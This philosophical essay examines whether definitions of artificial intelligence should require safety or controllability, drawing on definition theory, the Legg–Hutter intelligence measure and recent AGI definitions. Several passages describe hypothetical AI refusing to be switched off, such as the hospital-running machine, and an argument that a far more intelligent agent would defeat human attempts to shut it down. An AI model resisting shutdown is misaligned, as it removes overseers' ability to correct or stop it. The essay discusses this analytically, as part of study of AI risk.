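# Should the definition of artificial intelligence include safety or controllability?

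## What it means for a definition of AI to be normative

Most definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) describe what a machine can do. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) compared 55 policy, research and market documents and found four recurring features: perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving goals set in advance. Neither safety nor human control is among them. Some researchers regard this omission as a mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes to define AI as machines that pursue human objectives.

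A capability-based definition of AI depends only on what a system can do, while a normative definition also requires some desirable property, such as safety. Suppose engineers build a machine that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, but nobody, including the engineers, can stop it. The machine is a dangerous AI under a capability-based definition, but it may not be AI at all under a normative one. The two kinds of definition differ in normative content, the part of a term's meaning that concerns how a thing ought to be, or that praises or condemns it.

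Early formulations of AI were purely descriptive. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, given a precise enough description of it. In 1968 Minsky called AI the science of making machines do what would "require intelligence if done by men". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) presents the two formulations together. Neither formulation mentions safety or control, although the 1955 group already hoped for machines that would improve themselves.

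### A field, a property and a class of products

Part of the difficulty is that "AI" names several things. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, remarks that the term names both a field of research and some of that field's products. People also use it for a property, the intelligence that a machine has or lacks. A good definition of one of these can leave the others undefined.

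The field of AI can adopt safety as a goal without changing which machines count as AI. Rapaport defines AI as the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. He describes computer science as the study of what computation can achieve and how to achieve it "efficiently, practically, physically, and ethically", which gives the parent discipline an ethical aim. An unethical program is still a program, just as a treatment that harms patients is still part of medicine even though medicine aims at health.

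The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which software falls under the European Union's AI Act. They exclude, for example, a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, without having learned anything from data. Yet Wang recounts in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that the wider computing community has identified AI by a set of techniques including game playing and heuristic search. The Commission was setting the scope of a regulation, so historians of the field can still treat chess programs as AI.

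Wang defines the property of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Rapaport objects that Wang set out to delimit a research area but produced only a theory of intelligence, which is a fair complaint if one wanted a definition of the field. Wang's definition also doesn't match the legal class of products. The Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails as an example of an AI system, and it treats learning after deployment as optional. A filter that stops learning once released can therefore be an AI system under European law, though it hardly looks intelligent on Wang's definition.

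### Kinds of definition

How we should judge a definition depends on its author's purpose. Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* distinguishes three such purposes, which are reporting, stipulating and advocating. A reportive definition is a hypothesis about how people have used a term, and their usage can refute it. Someone who offered "AI is controllable machine intelligence" as a report would have to explain why people speak of uncontrollable AI without sensing a contradiction.

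A stipulative definition sets how readers should understand a term in some context. Hitchcock holds that such definitions can be wise or unwise but are neither true nor false, and that whoever stipulates a meaning must have the right to do so. Authors have that right in their own writings, as do legislators and the parties to a contract in their documents. Legal definitions are stipulations of this sort. One contract that Hitchcock cites excludes weekends and bank holidays in New York and New Jersey from its "business days", and that definition isn't false just because many firms do business on Saturdays.

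Stipulating a definition can make a claim certain without any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) introduces the made-up word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational without examining any. Similarly, if we stipulate that "AI" means controllable machines, we can be certain that AI is controllable, but we have learned nothing about whether any particular machine can be controlled.

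An individual researcher has no authority over how everyone else uses "AI", and Hitchcock argues that someone who tries to set a meaning for others without such authority is really advocating. He discusses what the philosopher Israel Scheffler called programmatic definitions, which attach to a social practice and change it. For example, defining a school's curriculum as all the educational experiences that pupils have under the school's influence makes the school responsible for much more than lessons. A proposal that researchers define AI as safe or controllable seems programmatic in this sense. Its merits depend on how adopting it would affect research, engineering and public debate, so a dictionary cannot settle the matter. Hitchcock also describes persuasive definitions, which often use the word "true" or "real", as in "true freedom". "Real AI is safe AI" would be one, and he would ask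 for the argument behind it.

A person can advocate a definition without putting normative content into it. Rapaport reads the 1955 conjecture as a prescriptive definition because it pointed researchers towards what they should work on. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the proposal containing it aimed to secure funding and did not attempt to define intelligence. Even if Rapaport is right, the conjecture prescribes a research programme and does not require the resulting machines to benefit anyone. Wang likewise calls his "working definition" prescriptive, meaning that it recommends a use of the word.

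Explication combines some respect for existing usage with a good deal of stipulation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave this name to the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one chosen for a purpose. He asked for four things, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are precise.
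- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to formulate general truths, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Similarity to existing usage is a weaker requirement than it may look. In Carnap's own example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on his work, common sense once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept served their research better. A defender of a normative definition can make the same argument for excluding uncontrollable machines from AI. Present usage includes them, which counts against the proposal but does not refute it. The defender must then show gains like those the biologists could show. "Controllable" would have to be exact enough to sort real systems, and the narrower class would have to support generalisations that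 the wider one does not. The added clause also makes the definition less simple.

Wang argues from the similarity test that a definition of "intelligence" that could not apply to a normal human being would be about something else. Nobody can redirect or switch off a normal adult at will, so if controllability were part of intelligence, most people would not be intelligent. Anyone who wants controllability in the definition of AI must therefore make it an extra condition on the artificial systems or an aim of the field, not part of intelligence itself.

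Carnap's criteria can conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively. A vague concept has no single correct replacement, only better and worse ones for a given purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Carnap's method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It examines what requirements a concept of AGI would have to meet to serve its purpose, and which candidates meet them. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language. That answer does not help much here, because whether people will be able to control AI is a good question, and "yes, by definition" does not answer it.

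### Four claims about values

People who discuss values in the definition of AI often run four claims together:

- Those who call a machine "intelligent" already praise it.
- People's values influence which definition of AI they choose.
- The definition of AI should require a desirable property, such as safety.
- AI ought to be safe, whatever its definition.

Only the claim that the definition should *require* a desirable property is an argument for a normative definition. The other claims are compatible with defining AI by capability alone.

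Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that AI ought to be safe, but this does not imply that safety belongs in the definition. Surgeons ought to be sober, yet a drunk surgeon is still a surgeon. Similarly, a person can consistently define AI as whatever has certain capabilities, C, and hold that whatever has C ought to be safe. If the definition also requires safety, the demand that AI be safe becomes trivial, because no unsafe machine counts as AI, and anyone making the demand has to restate it about machines with C. Getting from the moral demand to the definition requires a further premise, such as the empirical claim that engineers build safer machines when their field's definition mentions safety.

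Evaluation can also come after classification. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) proposes a redefinition in two steps. The first is to decide whether a technology has the relationship to human cognition that makes it AI, and the second is to determine whether it replaces, enhances or displaces that cognition. Although the paper addresses AI's effects on people, a technology judged unfavourably at the second step still counts as AI.

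Using "intelligent" as praise does not make a definition of AI normative either. Wang notes that in commerce the word often just means "more powerful" or "better", a usage he excludes from its core meaning. Even if he is wrong and the word does carry a compliment, the compliment might be for cleverness, which a burglar can also have. Hitchcock's guide allows a reportive definition to include the attitude a term conveys as well as the aspects of meaning that determine which things it covers. So a dictionary could record that "intelligent" is flattering and still define it in a way that covers a machine nobody can stop.

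Values can lead people to choose a definition without moral conditions. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) wanted a definition of "AI assistant" that would serve ethical and political discussion, and they chose one they call non-moralised. A moralised definition might have required that an assistant's function be to promote its user's well-being. They left that condition out partly because the ethical study of assistants was still young and partly because reasonable people disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue. These are good reasons, and they rest on value judgments.

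The same chapter complicates the opening question by distinguishing capability-based definitions of "assistant", which cover systems that can do certain things, from functional definitions, which cover systems that their developers intend to do those things. Suppose a system sends an e-mail its user would not have wanted. If the definition covers only systems that act in line with the user's expectations, this system was never an assistant. Under a functional definition, it is an assistant that has malfunctioned, which Keeling and colleagues find more useful for talking about safety. One could similarly define AI as machines whose function is to serve human interests. That definition is normative in a sense, but it requires only a good purpose, which is a much weaker condition than actual safety or controllability. The unstoppable machine might still qualify, as an AI that went badly wrong.

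### Safe, controllable and beneficial

Anyone who wants the definition to include a desirable property must say which one. Safety here means an acceptably low chance that a system causes serious harm in the setting where people use it. Controllability is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct or stop the system. A beneficial system tends to bring about what people want or what is good for them. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

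A guided missile that obeys every command of its operators is highly controllable, but it exists to cause serious harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers commonly confuse safety with whether a system does what its developers intended. In systems engineering, these are separate requirements, and safety means keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in undesirable or harmful ways, typically to protect lives, the natural environment or assets. The missile does exactly what its makers intended, but whether it is also beneficial depends on whose good one counts and on what the operators use it for.

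Imagine a machine that runs a country's hospitals superbly, wants only what is good for its patients, and refuses to let anyone switch it off. It is beneficial, at least for now, but nobody controls it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes this kind of case in a table that classifies very powerful AI by whether people control it and how it behaves. People may lose control of an AI that goes on improving human welfare, or keep control of one that is sometimes hostile to human interests. The worst outcome combines lost control with bad behaviour. It is harder to say whether the hospital machine is *safe*, because good conduct so far may be weak evidence about a system that nobody could correct if it changed.

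In the third case, a program aboard a space probe counts sunspots, and the probe's radio has failed permanently. Nobody can direct, correct or stop the program. It harms no one, but it also does no good because no one will ever see its counts. The program is therefore safe without being controllable or beneficial.

Control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties it to setting goals and achieving them, and concludes that individuals and groups can lose varying degrees of control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks). On this account, a definition of AI that required control would also have to specify how much control is needed and who must have it.

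Which machines count as AI depends on which property the definition requires. The hospital machine counts under a definition by benefit but not under one by controllability, while the sunspot counter counts only under a definition by safety. Some objections to a machine don't quite fall under any of the three properties. For example, an unharmed patient in one of those well-run hospitals might still ask who gave the machine the right to decide. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats safety as the reduction of harm, separates it from the promotion of human flourishing, and places questions of power and legitimacy largely outside both.

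## Definitions by capability alone

Capability-based definitions range from a phrase in a company's charter to a mathematical formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter presented the formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation because they wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. The equation is precise enough to show how omitting safety from a definition affects safety.

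### The Legg–Hutter measure

In this framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and earns money for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes its guess.

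Legg and Hutter use reward to tell the agent its task. They couldn't rely on verbal instructions, which don't work well even with dogs, so they borrowed the method of animal trainers. The agent's one fixed goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment can set it any task by deciding what earns reward.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

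- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- E is the set of environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
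- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the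 attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess and very little elsewhere, so it scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, scores highest. No computer can run AIXI or exactly calculate K, the measure's complexity term. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no finite set of tests can look for every regularity.

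Researchers still use the Legg–Hutter score, though loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a continuum. It places AGI at about the level of a median human and superintelligence far above that, beyond what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could do in ten years. The report uses the score as a theoretical basis for these rough markers but doesn't apply it literally.

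### An agent that refuses a harmful task

Suppose there were only three environments. In the coin game, which has weight 1/2, the agent guesses how coins will land. In the maze, with weight 1/4, it looks for the exit. In the water task, with weight 1/8, it earns its reward by disabling a town's water supply. Agent A earns full reward everywhere and scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. Agent B is just as skilled but refuses the water task because the task is harmful, so it earns nothing there and scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

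So the measure counts B's refusal as lower intelligence. Another agent, C, is willing to cut off the water but can't work out how, and it also scores 0.75. Anyone worried about safety would want the scores to tell B and C apart, since C becomes dangerous as soon as it learns a little more. The penalty for refusing depends on how simple the harmful environment is, not on how bad the harm is. If the coin game had been the harmful one, B would have scored 0.375.

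An agent that always takes the highest-reward course of action, as A does, cannot score below one that sometimes declines it. This holds even in the environments in E that reward restraint. If the water task rewarded the agent for leaving the pumps alone, A and B would both earn full marks.

The measure assumes that an agent will pursue whatever reward the environment offers. A machine whose only goal was to grow wheat, and which outwitted everyone who got in its way, would ignore the coins, the maze and the pumps, and score zero. Legg and Hutter discuss a related difficulty, which is that reward in people is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They grant that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they make that system part of the environment. They don't put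 the agent in charge of the reward, because an agent with full control of its own reward could award itself the maximum.

The Legg–Hutter measure therefore does not quite measure capability alone, because it records what an agent achieves if it has one particular motive. Scoring what each agent *could* earn if it tried would fix this, and would give A and B the same score of 0.875. The remaining problem would be one of measurement rather than definition, since testers would have the difficult task of finding out what B can do when B won't do it.

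For Legg and Hutter, qualities such as consciousness, emotion and free will matter only if they measurably affect performance. By that standard, some aspects of safety matter too. A robot that wrecks its own power supply loses future reward, so avoiding such damage raises its score. Harming people lowers the score only if it also reduces the robot's reward.

### How definitions of AGI compare

Definitions of AGI measure a system against humans rather than across an infinite set of environments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could work wherever people would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's paper was about nanotechnology and international security, so people have used the term to discuss danger from the start.

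OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but attaches no score. According to later reports, OpenAI and Microsoft considered a cruder economic test, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that products such as the iPhone also earn billions without being generally intelligent.

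Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) compares systems with skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the DeepMind thresholds: a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The Go program AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso, and the general systems of around 2024 were only "emerging" AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that a system's generality is not a yes-or-no matter, and they distinguish five degrees of it.

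Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI matches a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests, and gave each ability ten points out of a hundred. They then graded two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
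| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are mainly of interest for the method. Four months after the scores appeared, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that AGI had arrived. They give no percentage but conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do when we judge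 people. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading language models had already reached the expert tier. AI systems have since moved towards the superhuman tier. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

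Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 57% of the way to AGI, and soon afterwards Chen and colleagues concluded that AGI already exists. Models had improved a little in between, but much of the gap comes from the definitions and could arise even if the two groups agreed about values. Chen and colleagues argue that a general intelligence may have gaps, since no individual human masters every task. Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten abilities for a full score, and they gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories.

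The definitions also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that "Levels of AGI" treats autonomy as a separate dimension, which concerns how people and the system interact and doesn't affect the system's level. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence but makes responsible design and shared governance more urgent. It seems better to keep autonomy separate, because a system that could outdo people at every job but always waited for instructions would fail OpenAI's definition, yet it might still upend the economy.

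None of these definitions makes safety a condition of being AGI. OpenAI's charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which would be pointless if AGI did so by definition. "Levels of AGI" links its levels to the risks they introduce, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), so the risks follow from the classification. The definition from Hendrycks's group doesn't omit safety out of indifference, since Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety and the group's paper also defines "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI". David Danks, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that the idea of "better" should have ethics and safety "baked in", but he was talking about what people should build, and the article's tiers of evidence include no test of safety. Perhaps the closest to a safety condition is in a 2022 definition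 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which asks for "reliability" comparable to that of human intelligence, but a dangerous system, such as a weapon, can also be reliable.

These definitions also leave out motivation. Chen and colleagues' tiers and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities concern what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework is Google DeepMind's follow-up to "Levels of AGI", are the most explicit about this. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. They exclude what they call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, but they call these critical for decisions about deployment. In their terms, agent B has the same capabilities as agent A but a different propensity, which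 describes B much better than a score of 0.75 does. Their framework doesn't fully separate the two, though, because their definition of social cognition includes responding "appropriately" in social situations, and somebody has to judge what is appropriate.

### The case for neutrality

The argument for leaving safety out of the definition is roughly that researchers cannot study a risk until they can name its source. They also cannot measure that source together unless people with different values can accept the results. A machine's capability makes it possible for people to lose control of it. On this argument, the word for such machines should therefore pick them out by capability and leave their safety as a further question.

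If "AI" meant controllable machines, researchers would need another word for machines that people might lose control of. The special terms in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper avoid this problem because they name dangers by abilities. A pandemic AI, for example, is one that *can* engineer a new and virulent pathogen, whether or not it ever does. A supporter of a normative definition could keep "AI" for controllable machines and offer researchers a neutral term, such as "powerful machine", that covers both kinds. Researchers could still describe everything they can now, but everyone would have to relabel a large literature that uses "AI" for both. The naming argument for defining AI by capability is therefore one of convenience, though not a trivial one.

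Two testers who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a toy agent found its way out of a maze. They may well disagree on whether B was right to refuse the water task, particularly if the town belongs to an enemy in wartime. Keeling and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping moral conditions out of their definition of an AI assistant. *A Definition of AGI* may also support this reasoning, since its 33 authors include both Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on a list of benefits as they did on a list of abilities.

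*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states the claim about control most clearly. It argues that the Legg–Hutter score captures "what matters for control", because a more intelligent agent has more power to shape the parts of its environment that are relevant to its goals. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, and one is much more intelligent, that one will typically get its way. Suppose a machine must stay switched on to reach its goal, and people want to switch it off. If the machine's score is much higher than theirs, they will probably fail. The review adds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so intelligence alone does not ensure that a machine will share human goals.

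"Control" in that argument means the machine's power over its surroundings, whereas controllability is people's power over the machine. A very capable machine could in principle have great power over its surroundings and still be highly controllable. The review also reports a dissenting view from Eric Drexler, who argues that a collection of specialised AI tools could become superhuman at AI research without containing any agent that pursues a goal. Such a collection might therefore have no goals that conflict with ours. However, the review also reports the worry that people would have strong incentives to turn these tools into agents.

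A machine doesn't need a high general score to be dangerous, either. Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, but it would still beat nearly everyone in a conflict decided on a chessboard. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect that cyberwarfare AI could arrive before AGI. The claim about control therefore holds only in a weaker form. A machine needs some capability for people to lose control to it, but which capability varies from case to case, and a total score can hide it.

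### Choosing tasks and weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) generalize this worry. They define intelligence by capability, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. But they deny that anyone can add such capacities up, because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. If one model rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. Using human beings as the standard doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because human abilities are a small and peculiar selection of those possible. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans fail in the deep sea.

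GPT-5's total score depends considerably on the weights. It is 57% if all ten abilities count equally. It falls to 44% if long-term memory storage counts for 30% and the other nine abilities share the rest equally, and rises to 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count for 20% each and the other seven share the rest equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however high its score for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say that other weights could be reasonable and that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

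Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the problem by taking their weights from the theory of computation, which doesn't belong to any particular culture or species. They didn't entirely succeed, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used. Suppose that in another language the water task is the simplest environment, with weight 1/2, and the coin game has weight 1/8. Agent B, which refuses the water task, falls from 0.75 to 0.375, while an agent that fails only at the coin game rises from 0.375 to 0.75 and overtakes it. Legg and Hutter admit that such reversals can happen and that they know of no elegant solution, although they expect little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine is simple. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the tasks could be limited to those of current and future human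 interest. That would make the score more relevant to people, but the choice of tasks would then depend on what people care about.

It matters who makes these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that both the selection of benchmarks for "Levels of AGI" and any future revision of the levels remain tied to Google DeepMind, whose own systems the levels would grade.

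Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection seriously weakens the claim that a single capability score is neutral, but it doesn't support a normative definition. The choice of tasks reflects what people care about without requiring the machine to be safe. Adding safety to the score would make the problem worse. If safety were an eleventh ability with equal weight, a system that was perfect at the other ten but completely unsafe would still score 91%. Making safety a pass-or-fail condition would avoid that result, but comparing the machines that failed would still require a capability measure.

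The objection applies much less to a profile of separate scores. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights decide the order only when each system is better at something. The more closely abilities rise together, the less often this happens and the less information is lost in a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found many capabilities of AI systems to be highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations between abilities to be weak in AI systems, whose strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

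They could add that even a profile needs a list of abilities, and that nobody has shown ten to be the right number. This may not matter much for the study of risk. Someone who wants to know whether a system could help start a pandemic needs to test its knowledge of biology and its ability to plan, but not its sense of rhythm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves think a broad understanding of intelligence is useful for safety, because people with too narrow an idea of it could overlook a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways. A machine might design pathogens at an expert level and still fail at puzzles a child can solve, and anyone waiting for its total score to reach the human level would notice the danger too late.

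## Whether "intelligence" is already a term of praise

Most people are pleased when someone calls them intelligent. If praise is part of the word's meaning, every definition of AI already has some normative content, and requiring safety would only add to it. This depends on what the praise is for and whether it comes from the word itself or from the people who use it.

### Thick concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts that describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act cruel condemns it but also describes it, since an act can be bad without being cruel. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate while describing very little. As Pekka Väyrynen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that thick concepts are "guided by the world",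 because whether they apply depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because they often give people a reason to act.

Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. On one view, "rude" might mean roughly "bad because it causes offence by showing a lack of respect", which is a description plus the thin concept "bad". Williams and others held that a thick concept cannot be divided into such parts. In the best-known argument for their view, John McDowell imagines an outsider who cannot enter, even in imagination, into the moral outlook of the people who use a thick word such as "lewd". If a neutral description fixed what the word covers, an outsider who learned that description could predict which new cases those people would call lewd, but McDowell thinks the outsider would fail.

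Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider would fail, but they still separate evaluation from description. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain features, which the definition doesn't name, that make any distribution good. An outsider who doesn't know which features people think make a distribution good can't predict how they will use the word, even though the analysis contains only "good" and plain description.

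Philosophers also disagree about how thick words convey an evaluation. The most widely accepted view is that a sentence using a thick word is true only if the evaluation is correct. If so, nobody is chaste unless sexual restraint is good in some way. Väyrynen rejects this view. He thinks that speakers who call someone chaste normally convey approval of sexual restraint as a background assumption, which listeners pick up because most people who use the word do approve. The approval isn't the speaker's main point, and the sentence can be true without it. A critic of traditional sexual morality can therefore agree that someone is chaste but deny that this makes her any better.

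### Three tests for "intelligent"

Philosophers and linguists test such views by asking which sentences sound odd. The encyclopedia's examples use words like "cruel" and "chaste", but the same tests work on "intelligent".

Calling something intelligent seems to commit the speaker to its being good *at* something, but not to its being good. "Professor Moriarty is intelligent but wicked" doesn't sound like a contradiction, whereas "Making fun of him was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" does. But the Moriarty sentence is weak evidence that "intelligent" isn't a term of praise, because "courageous but wicked" isn't a contradiction either, and courage is a standard example of a thick concept. A courageous thief is still good in one respect. A better test is to deny that the intelligent thing is good in *any* respect, and "This program is intelligent but no good at working anything out" does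 sound contradictory.

Someone can use the word "intelligent" without approving. A burglar might complain that the new guard is, unfortunately, intelligent. The burglar means the word literally and would much prefer a stupid guard, but still credits the guard with an ability. The encyclopedia has a similar example, in which someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that next year's will be.

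In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter tested whether people can separate the evaluation in thick terms from the description. Their results suggest that speakers can cancel the evaluation more easily for positive terms than for negative ones. If "intelligent" behaves like other positive terms, it is unsurprising that we can call a burglar intelligent without approving of him. However, Willemsen and Reuter attribute the difference to the social norms that govern praise and blame, so easy cancelling may be weak evidence about what a term means.

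The remaining test is whether the word still implies praise in a negation or a question. People who reject the morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde isn't chaste, or even to ask whether she is, because either sentence suggests that chastity is good. Talk about people's intelligence is somewhat similar. "Is your son intelligent?" suggests that it would be good if he were, and a parent who objects to ranking children by intelligence might refuse to answer. But a security engineer who asks whether a piece of malware is intelligent isn't suggesting that it would be good if it were.

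Whether the word expresses praise therefore depends on the subject, which fits Väyrynen's view that such evaluations arise from how a word is used. This doesn't refute the rival view, because its defenders could reply that the engineer is using a separate technical sense of the word.

The guard, Moriarty and the malware have competence in common. They are good at working things out in the way that a good knife is good at cutting, whoever holds it. One could even deny that calling them intelligent is an evaluation, since an observer can count how often a program reaches its goals without approving of anything. Either way, the word doesn't imply moral goodness or safety.

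Philippa Foot's argument about rudeness shows how the two kinds of value can be confused. She claimed that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it. The parallel argument about machines would be that a machine that achieves its goals in many environments is intelligent, and is therefore good in a way. The conclusion repeats the premise if "good in a way" means "good at achieving goals", and doesn't follow if it means "good to have around", as the example of the burglar shows.

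### Intelligence as a claim to rank

Even if praise isn't part of the meaning of "intelligence", people may have used the word as praise for so long that it affects how they think. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) calls intelligence a thick concept and traces how people have used it to justify their power over others.

Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Aristotle argued that people with more reason were by nature masters and those who lacked it were by nature slaves. Christian Europe mostly ranked piety above mental ability and justified kings by divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, republicans used versions of Aristotle's argument to oppose hereditary rule, and colonial powers used them to justify conquest. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", set out in 1869 to show that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life.

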